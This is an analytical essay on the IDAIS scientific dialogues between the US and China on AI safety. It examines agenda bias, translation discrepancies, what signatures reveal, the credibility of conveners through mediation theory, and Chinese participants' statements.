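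| London, 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | Check the identity of users of the most dangerous models; delay wider release where necessary | Build national capacity to test models; coordinate on compulsory screening of DNA orders |

The signatories' main concern changed more between Beijing and London than their proposed remedies did. Two of the five Beijing red lines already concerned weapons and cyberattacks, but they covered what an AI system must never do. The London signatories worried about what criminals, terrorists and lone individuals would do with AI. They predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year, and presented loss of control as one of the broader risks still ahead. Like the earlier signatories, they wanted tests before release and a larger role for governments. They also wanted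 a legal compact to settle which capabilities would trigger tests and delays, because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough.

The London statement gives Washington and Beijing a common opponent. It omits cyberattacks that either government might carry out, which would be a much harder subject for a mixed group. The signatories in Venice had asked states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. Both choices are consistent with the guide's advice to avoid subjects that set the countries against each other.

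Whatever the danger under discussion, the proposed remedies included closer control of the most advanced models. A reader could see this as a sign of agenda bias, but the organizers' preferences are only one possible explanation. Tests before release might be a sensible response to several dangers. The remedies might also have stayed similar because many of the same scientists returned from one meeting to the next.

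The calls for research money deserve a little more suspicion. All five statements call in some form for more spending on safety research. The Oxford signatories wanted governments to fund academic and non-profit work, and in Venice they called for global funds equal to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. FAR.AI does safety research, and many of the scientists work in universities that do too, so both organizers and guests could gain from this funding. Experts in most fields think their field needs more money, and they are sometimes right, but a government official reading these recommendations would be wise to get advice from someone who would not benefit.

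Guest and colleagues suggested that a published readout could also name questions on which participants remained uncertain or divided. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements report no disagreement among participants, although the Venice signatories did say that scientists needed to build further consensus on risks and red lines. A statement that everyone can sign leaves out points that some would reject, so an outsider cannot tell whether participants disagreed about a missing subject or never discussed it.

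### Differences between the English and Chinese texts

Wording can also differ between languages. In the English version of the Oxford statement, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades." The Chinese version uses *jiang* (将), "will", instead of "may", so a Chinese reader would see a firmer prediction.

The English and Chinese versions of the London text have larger discrepancies. Near the end, the English version lists "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" as at stake, while the Chinese version, which Tsinghua AIR labels the official translation, lists hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The two versions also define a non-state actor differently. In English, the term covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. In Chinese, it means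 someone acting without a government's authorization. A private hacking firm under contract to a state could fit the English definition but not the Chinese one.

These differences do not consistently favour either country, and careless translation seems a more likely cause than an attempt to slant the text. They do matter for the claim that everyone agreed, because Tsinghua AIR describes the English text as the original, and participants who relied on the Chinese version may have endorsed slightly different claims. Guest and colleagues had recommended glossaries of technical terms in both languages, partly because some AI safety terms have different nuances in Chinese and English.

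### What a list of signatures can show

Whether a joint statement is evidence of what scientists in general think depends heavily on how the organizers chose the guests.

Suppose a convener could invite any of 200 senior AI scientists, and an outsider wants to know whether 60% of them (120) or only 10% (20) believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Twelve guests come, and all twelve sign a statement saying that it could. For simplicity, assume that every scientist who believes this would sign and no one else would.

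If the convener drew the twelve names at random, the chance of twelve signatures in the 60% case would be

120/200 × 119/199 × 118/198 × … × 109/189,

or about 1 in 580. In the 10% case the same calculation starts at 20/200 and ends at 9/189, which gives about 1 in 48 trillion. Twelve signatures would therefore be about 84 billion times more likely if 60% of the scientists were concerned than if 10% were. The outsider could forget about the lower figure, and might well suspect that the true one was above 60%.

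If the convener picked all twelve guests because they were known to share the concern, all twelve would sign whether the true figure was 60% or 10%. Even at 10%, there are twenty such people, enough to fill the seats. The signatures therefore wouldn't help the outsider tell which figure was right.

If the convener picked six guests for their concern and drew the other six at random from everyone left, twelve signatures would be roughly 890,000 times more likely in the 60% case. An outsider can learn a lot from a few guests chosen without regard to their opinions, provided the outsider knows how they were chosen.

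IDAIS invitations are certainly not random, but they are unlikely to depend only on concern about AI, since organizers also want eminent and influential people. The published lists name those who signed, not those who declined an invitation or attended without signing. Adding up the names from the five meetings would also count some people more than once. Andrew Yao signed at Oxford, Beijing and Venice, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, signed at the last two. Some signatories also work for the organizers. The Venice list in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* includes four SAIF staff members and Gleave of FAR.AI, and an outsider learns nothing new about those organizations from their signatures.

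Writers on AI policy have used the statements to support both modest and ambitious claims. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the Oxford and Beijing texts as examples of joint statements in which Americans and Chinese acknowledge threats from AI. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) say they know of fewer Chinese than American company leaders who have warned of catastrophe, but they mention the corporate signatories in Beijing. Both uses are fair because they require only that some people hold the view. Concordia AI made a broader claim, taking the Shanghai meeting as a sign of growing consensus among leading Chinese and international experts. A list of invited signatories cannot establish that consensus is growing, and Concordia AI's chief executive was one of the signatories.

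The statements still show that several eminent scientists in China were willing to publicly sign a warning about extreme risk, which is enough to refute the claim that only Westerners worry about it. They also show that people from both countries could agree in writing on particular measures. Guest and colleagues saw one purpose of a readout as making it known that experts in both countries were concerned, and a few credible names from each side can do that. Finding out how many Chinese or American scientists agree would require a survey of people the convener had not chosen.

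### Other ways to choose topics

Guest and Williams instead chose topics that people could discuss without spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or revealing what their own country's systems can do. Their list includes lessons from each country's regulations, ways to audit models, red lines, and methods to stop AI systems from seeking excessive influence. This approach should reassure a security official who fears leaks, but it does little about agenda bias, because Guest and Williams start from the aim of managing catastrophic risk and then remove the topics that might give away secrets.

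For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Saad Siddiqui, the SAIF policy researcher, and colleagues analysed more than 40 policy and corporate governance documents from the US and China. They looked at the AI risks covered in the documents, including poor reliability and too little information for users about how systems work, and at the forms of governance favoured, such as new institutions. Topics with support in both countries' documents are candidates for a dialogue.

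Comparing Chinese and American documents, unlike relying on a guest list, identifies both sides' concerns before the convener invites anyone. If a topic appears in documents from both countries, participants have little basis for claiming that a Californian non-profit invented it. Other researchers can also repeat the analysis and dispute the results. The analysis also covers a wider range of risks, including the harm that an error-prone system can cause long before it threatens humanity.

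A rough version of the same test can be applied to the IDAIS statements. In Venice, the signatories wanted countries to recognize each other's safety frameworks. A year later, according to Concordia AI, the Global AI Governance Action Plan released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai proposed shared platforms for mutually recognized safety tests. The plan is imperfect evidence of Beijing's position because the conference issued it, rather than the central government directly. But it suggests that interest in mutual recognition of tests is not limited to Western conveners.

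A researcher who compares documents still has to judge which texts to include and whether two passages are about the same risk. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全), for instance, can mean either "safety" or "security", so a careless reader could find agreement where one government was writing about faulty software and the other about foreign spies. Siddiqui has a post at SAIF, so he is not an outsider either, but outsiders can examine his method, unlike a private invitation list.

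Published documents can also lag behind events. A convener who discussed only what both governments had already written down would miss a danger that scientists had noticed first, and early warning is one of the better reasons to bring scientists together. The London signatories thought some of the harm they feared was less than a year away.

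## When a convener with a stake can be believed

American scientists can read what Chinese officials have published about AI safety, but they cannot tell from it whether those officials would keep to an agreement. Chinese scientists have the same difficulty with American policy documents. The convener of a dialogue talks privately to people from both countries, so its impressions could help. But it also wants the two sides to agree, so participants have to decide how much to trust its assurances.

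Political scientists have long argued about a similar problem in war, which is whether a third party who helps enemies negotiate has to be unbiased. Many practitioners believe so, but others point to mediators who succeeded despite obvious interests of their own. Since the early 2000s, several researchers have approached the dispute by asking when the parties have good reason to believe what a mediator tells them.

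### The trouble with a mediator who only wants peace

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, compares two warnings. In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri, Argentina's ruler, that Britain would fight to get them back. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Haig was right, but he sympathized with the British and would have wanted Argentina to withdraw even if Britain would not fight, so Galtieri had reason to discount the warning. In 1999, Russian envoys told the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Russia was friendly to Serbia and had little reason to exaggerate NATO's determination. Kydd acknowledges that at least one scholar disputes this reading of Milošević's decision.

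To explain the difference, Kydd built a model in which two parties divide a prize. The holder has most of it and would rather keep its share than fight. The challenger may be willing to fight for more, but only the challenger knows how much it would lose by fighting. The mediator gets an imperfect hint about this and tells the holder whether the challenger is likely to fight. The holder then makes one offer, and the challenger either accepts it or goes to war. Economists call the mediator's message "cheap talk" because the mediator gives up nothing to send it. The holder should believe the message only if the mediator would not gain by lying.

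The mediator's motives depend on how much it loses if war breaks out and on β, a number for how much it cares about the holder's share. If β is 1, the mediator cares about that share as much as the holder does. Kydd calls the mediator unbiased if β is 0, which means it wants only to avoid war and does not mind how the parties divide the prize.

In Kydd's numerical example, the holder has 60% of the prize and a 40% chance of winning a war. There is a 50% chance that the challenger prefers war to keeping its 40%. The mediator's hint is wrong 40% of the time, and war reduces the payoffs of both the holder and the mediator by 0.3, with the whole prize worth 1. Solving Kydd's equations for these values gives the following results if the holder believes whatever the mediator says.

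| What the mediator has learned | What it tells the holder | Holder's offer to the challenger | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| The challenger probably won't fight | The truth | 50% | 20% |
| The challenger probably won't fight | That it probably will | 58% | 3% |
| The challenger probably will fight | The truth | 58% | 5% |
| The challenger probably will fight | That it probably won't | 50% | 30% |

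A mediator makes war less likely by warning the holder that the challenger will probably fight, whatever the mediator has learned. An unbiased mediator would therefore always give this warning. The holder can work this out, so it learns nothing from the warning, even when the warning is true.

A mediator that cares about the holder's share has a reason to admit that the challenger is probably bluffing, because the holder can then keep more. If β is the weight the mediator puts on the holder's share, then once it learns of the probable bluff, its expected payoff is 0.48β − 0.06 from honesty and 0.416β − 0.01 from lying. Honesty is better for it only if β is above about 0.78, so in this example the holder can believe only a mediator that cares about the holder's share at least nearly as much as the holder does. If β is above about 1.38, the holder can't rely on the mediator either, because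 it would hide real dangers to discourage concessions.

Besides warning one side about the other's determination, mediators draft proposals, arrange the agenda and flatter people, and Kydd does not claim that the warnings matter more. He does conclude that few people can give useful warnings, because a mediator has to both favour the side being warned and know something new about the other. Haig understood British intentions because of his long dealings with British officials, but those dealings had probably also made him sympathetic to the British.

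### Vouching for the other side's good faith

Countries that might restrain their AI developers have a slightly different problem, because each may fear that if it holds back, the other will go ahead anyway. Kydd studied this kind of mistrust in *The Honest Broker* (2005), a working paper he later published as *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006).

Two parties decide at the same moment whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 1, and if neither does, each gets 0. A party that cooperates alone loses an amount *a*, while the party that cheats it gains *b*. For a trustworthy party, *b* is no more than 1, so it would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than cheat it. But it will still cooperate only if

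*b* ≤ 1 + *a* − *a*/θ,

where θ is the chance, in its own estimation, that the partner will cooperate. Suppose *a* is 0.2. A party that gives its partner an even chance of cooperating will cooperate if cheating would gain it up to 0.8. If it thinks the chance is only one in five, it will cooperate only if cheating would gain it 0.2 or less. A mediator who raises θ with a credible assurance can therefore change what a party does.

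The mediator in this model knows something about each party's past behaviour and privately tells the other party whether to trust it. If the mediator gains from cooperation and does not mind when one party cheats the other, it will vouch for both regardless of what it knows. If it favours one party, it will vouch for that party. When the parties and the mediator meet only once, the mediator will be honest with both only if it prefers no deal to a deal in which either party cheats the other, a preference Kydd calls exploitation aversion. The mediator must also not stand to lose too much from conflict, or it will say whatever might prevent it.

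Bias towards one side helps a mediator in the first model but hurts in the second, because the mediator there has to be honest with both parties. In both models, a mediator who cares only about getting agreement fails. Kydd notes that practitioners rarely mention this. When George Mitchell, a former US senator, began mediating in Northern Ireland, he assured the parties that his only interest was to be helpful. He presumably meant to reassure them, but according to the model, a mediator whose only interest really was to help would have trouble building trust.

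### Evidence from wars and civil wars

Some evidence supports the first model. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which a challenger tended to do worse when the mediator was its own ally. This is consistent with parties making concessions on a friend's advice. But many of those mediators were great powers, which could also have pressured their allies.

Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, reached the opposite conclusion, that impartial mediators generally did better than biased ones. He tested his own model on SHERFACS, a data set of disputes that rates third parties' bias on a five-point scale, using their aid to either side, public statements or past relations. He separated light mediation, such as carrying messages and clarifying issues, from heavier forms, such as drafting a settlement. Mediation that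 addressed the parties' uncertainty about each other worked better than other kinds of intervention, including coercion.

Rauchhaus and Kydd may disagree less than it seems. Rauchhaus calls a mediator impartial if its preferred outcome lies between the two settlements on offer, while Kydd's unbiased mediator has no preference about the outcome. Kydd points out in his later paper that their findings therefore need not conflict, and that both found that a mediator who only wants to avoid war is ineffective.

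Research on civil wars provides some support for using biased mediators. *Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson, 2009) examined the contents of peace agreements reached since 1989. Svensson argued that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end, which gives them a reason to rush the parties into a weaker agreement, while biased mediators take care to protect their own side. His later summary of his work, *Research on Bias in Mediation* (Svensson, 2013), reports that biased mediators did better at securing terms such as power-sharing, the return of displaced civilians and outside security guarantees. An earlier study of his, on internal conflicts from 1989 to 2003, found that mediators who favoured the government were particularly effective at bringing about settlements. He argues that governments fear rebels will exploit any recognition they gain, and that rebels can ease this fear by accepting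 a mediator close to the government.

The results depend partly on how researchers define bias and success. Svensson classed a mediation effort as biased if any of the mediators was biased, so neutral mediators may have contributed to some of the success attributed to biased mediation. Good terms in an agreement also do not guarantee a lasting peace, and an essay in E-International Relations criticizes scholars who favour biased mediation for judging success almost solely by the deals it produces.

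Nobody assigns mediators to wars at random, so studies of mediation also face a selection problem. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to offer their services. His argument depends on the claim that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, which he supports with qualitative evidence and presents only as plausible. According to the theoretical paper *Biased Mediation*, disputants in turn accept a biased mediator only if the bias is not too great, and such a mediator can then be as effective as an unbiased one. A researcher who looks only at mediations that took place would miss the mediators whom the parties refused.

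Findings on eagerness for agreement are more consistent than those on bias, which don't settle whether bias helps in general. Kydd and Rauchhaus both found that eagerness for agreement undermines a mediator's credibility, and Svensson thinks it weakens the agreements. This is more relevant to AI dialogues because wanting an agreement is usually why organizations start them.

### What an AI-risk organization has reason to say

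An AI-risk organization can be impartial between China and the United States and still be eager for them to agree on the dangers of AI. That makes it resemble Kydd's unbiased mediator, who has trouble being believed. American and Chinese participants are each more likely to support joint measures if they think the other side is sincere about restraint. The convener therefore has a motive to tell each side that the other is sincere, whether or not it thinks so.

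FAR.AI described the Chinese officials at the Beijing meeting as enthusiastic, which is a mild assurance of this sort. The description may be accurate, but FAR.AI had a reason to write it even if the officials had only been polite, and an American reader had no easy way to ask them. That evidence alone should not change a sceptic's mind about Beijing's intentions. Published accounts of IDAIS do not show that its organizers have ever given a participant a false assurance.

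An AI-risk organization might also be averse to exploitation, which would give it a reason to be honest. If it believes that restraint in one country achieves nothing while the other carries on, it would prefer no agreement to one that only one side kept, and it would want to warn either side when it doubted the other would comply.

But suppose the convener believes that any slowdown, in any country, reduces the danger. It would then prefer restraint by one country to restraint by neither, so it would have reason to vouch for both governments even if it distrusted one of them. Kydd thinks that few mediators would welcome either side exploiting the other. An organization concerned only with the world's total risk from AI could welcome it without preferring either country. Its assurances would be unreliable because of its agenda bias, but the country that restrained itself alone would probably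 accuse it of national bias.

In the trust model, a mediator also loses credibility if it considers conflict too harmful, and few harms are greater than human extinction. The more firmly a convener believes that failure could lead to extinction, the harder it is for others to trust its assurances. Kydd assumes that mediators have no commitment to honesty for its own sake. Many conveners surely have one, but a participant who has just met them cannot observe it.

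### Reputation as a reason for honesty

A mediator that expects to be hired again can lose future work by lying. In a repeated version of Kydd's trust model, new parties hire the same mediator each time until it vouches for someone who then cheats, after which nobody hires it again. Under these conditions, even a mediator that has a limited bias, or that cares only about agreement, can have reason to tell the truth, though one with too much bias still does better by lying.

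A small example with invented numbers shows how this could work for a convener. Suppose a false assurance would gain it 1, perhaps because a joint statement goes through that would otherwise have failed. If participants discovered the lie, the convener would lose 4 in reputation. It reports truthfully only if the expected loss is greater than the gain:

chance of detection × 4 > 1.

The convener does better by lying if the chance of detection is below 0.25. At 0.2, the expected loss from lying is only 0.8, but at 0.3 it rises to 1.2, and the convener does better by being honest.

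The loss of 4 could come from future meetings. If each future meeting is worth 1 when it happens, but the convener now values each at only 80% of the one before it, the series is worth 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …, or 4. A convener less sure of its future that used 50% would have only 1 to lose, so even certain detection would only cancel the gain. In this respect, an organization with secure funding and plans for many more meetings is easier to believe than one that expects to hold a single event.

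Urgency, by contrast, makes a convener harder to believe. Kydd gives the example of President Bill Clinton, who mediated between Israeli and Palestinian leaders at Camp David in 2000. Success would have brought him an enormous reward, and he was unlikely to get another such chance. The United Nations, or a Scandinavian country that specializes in mediation, expects to mediate for longer and so has more reason to protect its reputation. An AI-risk organization that thinks the next two years will be decisive is closer to Clinton's position. If it valued an agreement now at 2 instead of 1, the chance of detection would have to be above 0.5 to keep it honest.

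Repeated meetings, like those of IDAIS, make detection more likely, because returning scientists can compare what the organizers told them with what has happened since. Direct contact between participants probably helps even more. A Chinese scientist who has heard that American laboratories are ready to accept outside tests can ask an American colleague or write to a former co-author. If each such contact independently had a 10% chance of exposing a false assurance, one would not be enough to deter the convener in the example. Three would give a chance of about 27%, which is just enough.

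Outside scrutiny can help too. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that deception is riskier for mediators from democracies because their countries' media are more likely to uncover it. SAIF is based in a country with a free press, but the confidentiality that protects frank participants can also hide an organizer's dishonesty from journalists. Kydd mentions that private judges at medieval trade fairs addressed a similar problem by keeping records of merchants accused of breaking contracts, which any trader could consult before doing business. Participants in a dialogue have no such record of a convener's private assurances unless they tell each other what they were promised.

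Svensson argues that insiders, people who belong to the community in dispute, have a further reason to be candid, because lying is risky when they must go on dealing with the same people afterwards. Insiders also tend to take on easier conflicts, so candour does not explain all of their better results. The four professors who started IDAIS are insiders of a sort, because they need the respect of other scientists long after a dialogue ends, and two of them work in China. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2023) found advantages in having mediators close to each side, which suggests that a mixed group of founders may be easier to believe than a single organization.

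Reputation is a crude check, however. A convener could honestly vouch for a sincere scientist whose government changed its policy a year later. In Kydd's game, the mediator would still lose its job. If participants were that strict, a cautious convener would stop vouching for anyone, since it is never punished for giving a warning.

### Where the comparison with war breaks down

All these models have two fixed parties that can decide whether to fight, concede or cooperate, whereas a scientist at IDAIS can decide only what to say and whether to sign. The scientists may also come from several countries, and a Chinese and an American safety researcher may agree with each other more than with their colleagues at home. It would then be hard to say which side the convener might favour.

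Dialogues also differ from Kydd's repeated game, in which the parties hire the mediator and can dismiss it, because the convener chooses the participants. A scientist who has lost confidence in the convener can do little but decline the next invitation. The convener loses almost nothing if many others could take the seat, but it would lose far more if a Turing Award winner walked out. The most eminent participants therefore do the most to keep it honest, whether or not they intend to.

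US and Chinese interests may conflict less than those of enemies in a war. Kydd points out that cheap talk works well when people want the same thing, and that nobody has a reason to lie to a stranger who asks the time. If both countries want to avoid losing control of AI, each should be fairly willing to believe the other about how to prevent it. But mistrust returns when a safety measure would also make one of them lose a commercial or military lead.

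A convener can also seem partial for reasons unrelated to its honesty. Norway supported the Tamil Tigers' capacity to take part in peace talks in Sri Lanka, and many of the Sinhalese majority came to see it as partial to the rebels. Svensson considers that support necessary for the process. Treating unequal parties identically can leave the weaker one at a disadvantage, but helping it looks like taking sides. A convener that gave one delegation extra interpreters or briefings could face the same complaint on a much smaller scale.

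The largest difference is that scientists can check some of the evidence themselves. If an organizer tells them that an AI system deceived its testers, they can read how the experiment worked, question the people who ran it and perhaps repeat it, without having to trust the organizer's motives. Statements about what a government intends are much harder to test, so the models apply more strongly to them.

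Even when participants can check the evidence, the convener has some influence because it can choose which results to present. Presenting ten sound experiments that suggest danger and omitting five that don't would mislead the group. The fear of exposure does little to prevent this, because nobody has lied. If the convener has invited someone who knows about the other five, that person can mention them.

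The convener may also know less than it thinks. Kydd observes that if parties have a reason to bluff each other, they have the same reason to bluff a mediator whose word the other side trusts. A scientist who wanted the other country to slow down could tell the organizers that laboratories at home had become more cautious than they really had. Even if the organizers passed this on in good faith, their honesty would not make the claim more reliable.

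## What Chinese scientists who take part have said and done

Kydd's models suggest when Chinese participants ought to believe a convener, but only the participants' own words and actions can show whether they do. Five participants have taken part often enough and said enough in public to follow closely. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University co-founded IDAIS. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, has directed Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Xue Lan is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), and Zeng Yi is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

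None of the five appears to have said publicly whether SAIF or FAR.AI treats its Chinese guests fairly. No known survey or interview study covers participants' views of the conveners either. Readers can only infer what these scientists think of the organizers from their attendance, their institutions' decisions and their remarks on related subjects.

### Attendance and signatures

Each of the five has signed at least three IDAIS statements. IDAIS lists the signatories of the first three statements. Concordia AI named some of the Shanghai signatories, and Tsinghua University named Yao and Zhang among the London signatories. "Unconfirmed" in the table means the person may or may not have signed.

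| | Oxford, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Signed | Signed | Signed | Unconfirmed | Signed |
| Fu Ying | Did not sign | Signed | Signed, took part remotely | Signed | Unconfirmed |
| Xue Lan | Did not sign | Signed | Signed, took part remotely | Signed | Unconfirmed |
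| Zeng Yi | Signed | Signed | Signed, took part remotely | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Most of the wider Chinese group also signed again, and the absences don't look like a protest. Thirteen people from Chinese institutions and companies signed in Beijing, and eight of them signed in Venice six months later. Four of the other five were business people, including the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance. They may have signed in Beijing because the meeting was close to their offices, and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, did sign in Venice. The fifth person who didn't sign again was the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, whose director signed both times.

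A scientist who returns did not find the last meeting bad enough to stay away. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) mentions that Fu, Xue and Zeng joined the Venice discussions by video call. Remote signatures like theirs are weaker evidence, because a call takes far less time than a trip to Italy.

At least one guest at the first meeting did not sign the statement. Tsinghua AIR, Zhang's institute, reported that more than 20 scientists and governance experts met near Oxford on 18–20 October 2023 and that "some participants" (部分与会者) signed. IDAIS lists 20 signatories, three of whom now lead FAR.AI or SAIF. Between one and about a dozen people attended without signing, depending on whether the institute counted the organizers. The institute did not give their names or reasons, and a guest with a government job might have needed permission to sign anything. Still,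 the abstentions suggest that guests were free to refuse.

### Lending an institution's name

As conveners of the first meeting, Yao and Zhang endorsed a purpose that included preventing human extinction, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*. Yao is dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which co-hosted the 2025 meeting with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Researchers from both institutions had signed the Venice statement the year before, so both co-hosts knew how SAIF ran a meeting before holding one with it.

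A co-host takes a larger risk than a guest but can also gain more. If a foreign partner embarrasses its Chinese host, the host may have to explain itself to officials and funders long after the event. After the Shanghai discussions, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, which must have raised the standing of the institutions that brought them there.

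SAIF has also had contact with Yao's colleagues outside the dialogues. In March 2026, Fynn Heide led a SAIF delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI, where Yao is dean, for a joint seminar on AI safety. Tsinghua reported the visit alongside its news of the London declaration and described SAIF as the organizer of IDAIS. This is the best evidence that Yao's college is comfortable with SAIF itself, and not only with the eminent scientists who attend the meetings. But the visit came about a month before the London dialogue and may have been partly to plan it, and universities receive many visitors they have no strong opinion about.

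Tsinghua's coverage has given the organizers more credit over time. In its report on the Oxford meeting, Tsinghua AIR credited the four professors with convening it and did not mention FAR.AI. For Venice, the institute republished an article from a WeChat account that appears to belong to SAIF, the organizer. The institute's London report named SAIF as a host. Tsinghua may have grown more willing to acknowledge the organizer, or SAIF may have started supplying the text.

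The institutes led by these scientists fairly routinely work with foreign organizations that have a view on AI risk, not only with SAIF. During the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, CISS and I-AIIG co-hosted a workshop on AI emergencies with Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, among others. A year later, I-AIIG ran a UN side event in Geneva with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (Tsinghua I-AIIG, *I-AIIG Co-hosts Official Side Event of the First UN Global Dialogue*, 2026).

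Chinese scientists also have domestic alternatives to Western conveners. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of leading institutions with government support, presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its creation as a pivotal moment for China's governance of advanced AI. In July 2026 the association held a closed-door dialogue on AI safety and critical infrastructure, and the co-hosts included CISS and Yao's institute at Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

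Chinese hosts can also attract famous foreign scientists. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both took part in the association's public session at the 2025 conference. Yao therefore does not depend on SAIF to meet such scientists in China, although the IDAIS meeting that week may have helped persuade some of them to travel.

### Public remarks

Zhang has given the dialogues the warmest praise. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, a press release from the organizer FAR.AI, quoted him as saying that IDAIS results had served many governments, including China's, as a "critical and credible source of references" for their policies. If he was right, officials in Beijing do not dismiss a text because an American non-profit helped to produce it. But Zhang co-founded the series, and he named no law or policy that had drawn on it, so his claim is hard to check.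 He was also praising the statements, which could be useful to a government whether or not the organizers had run the meetings fairly.

Zhang was evidently willing to sign a more demanding statement than he would have written himself. In March 2024, two weeks after the Beijing dialogue, he told a forum in the same city that AI developers should spend 10% of their funds on studying risk, Yicai Global reported. The Oxford statement, which he had signed, called for a third. The two percentages may refer to different budgets, and he may have thought a lower figure more realistic for his audience. He also said the risk from current models was still manageable.

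Yao shares the organizers' concern about loss of control. In *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025), an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he said that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms and that people might struggle to control systems smarter than themselves. He also promoted Shanghai, his birthplace, as a future world centre for AI safety governance. A dialogue in Shanghai that produces a "Shanghai Consensus" serves that ambition. The article linked the consensus to the World AI Conference and did not mention SAIF.

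Fu has been much more critical of Washington. At a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she accused the United States of consistently trying to block China's technological progress, and called geopolitical interference a third level of concern about AI safety, after the risks of current applications and future systems. Bengio, who was on the same panel, feared that bad actors would misuse open-source AI, but Fu thought openness helped people find and fix flaws sooner. Yet she praised the international safety report that Bengio had led and said Chinese scientists were "broadly aligned" with foreign colleagues on safety, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). She signed the Shanghai statement five months later.

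Her response to the London text would be especially informative because that text recommends delaying the release of some powerful models, particularly open ones. It is unconfirmed whether she signed it.

Xue and Zeng spoke by video at a panel on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026. Their appearance drew criticism in Washington. Senator Bernie Sanders chaired the panel, and the other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Zeng said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement calling for a halt to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Xue and Zeng are clearly willing to appear with committed advocates, so their presence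 at IDAIS does not show special confidence in SAIF.

Zeng came closest to describing whom he would trust. He asked for scientists who speak "from the perspective of science, not from the perspective of benefit", and thought the four speakers on the panel met that standard. He did not apply it to dialogue organizers. SAIF could point out that it takes no money from companies that build AI, but a sceptic could reply that its donors also want particular results.

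Xue told the panel that international efforts on AI risk were fragmented and not effective enough. He mentioned the AI summits, the UN's new bodies, and other regional and bilateral initiatives, but not IDAIS, although the London dialogue had ended less than two weeks earlier. He also did not mention IDAIS in a July interview with People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper (translated by Pekingnology, 2026). In that interview, he called loss of control the most concerning kind of AI risk and credited China and the UN with leading the response.

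The People's Daily interview is good evidence that Xue's concern is more than politeness towards Western hosts, because he expressed it to a domestic audience in an official newspaper. His silence about IDAIS is harder to interpret, because the interviewer was asking about China's role in the world and a party newspaper is an unlikely place to thank an American non-profit.

### Why their testimony is limited

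Organizers choose which remarks to publish, and few would publish a complaint. American advocates also collect favourable statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American non-profit that warns of catastrophe from AI, gathers remarks by Chinese officials and prominent figures as proof that they want to coordinate. The quotations may all be accurate, but a collection made for that purpose cannot show how common such views are.

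Chinese institutions also report selectively. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), published by Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, presents the Sanders panel as a "rare alignment" between scholars of the two countries. It leaves out an open disagreement in which Zeng rejected Krueger's pessimism and argued that a superintelligent system could be highly altruistic if people improved their own conduct first. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) is the institute's own version of Xue's answers. In it he says that people must learn to "embrace" the change that AI brings, while in Pekingnology's transcript he says they must learn to "cope with" it. The institute may have worked from his notes, but an outsider who read only its version would still get a slightly more positive impression of what he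 said.

Many of these participants have close ties to the state. Xue told Sanders that he and Zeng had served together on the committee that developed China's principles for governing AI. In July 2025 Yao joined Hinton at a meeting with Shanghai's party secretary, a Politburo member. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* mentions that in Munich in February 2026 Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. It also cautions that experts' views are not official policy, though they help shape the debate inside China. Participants with such ties would probably stop attending IDAIS if senior officials objected, so their attendance suggests that officials at least tolerate the series. But it could also reflect official interest more than personal trust in the organizers.

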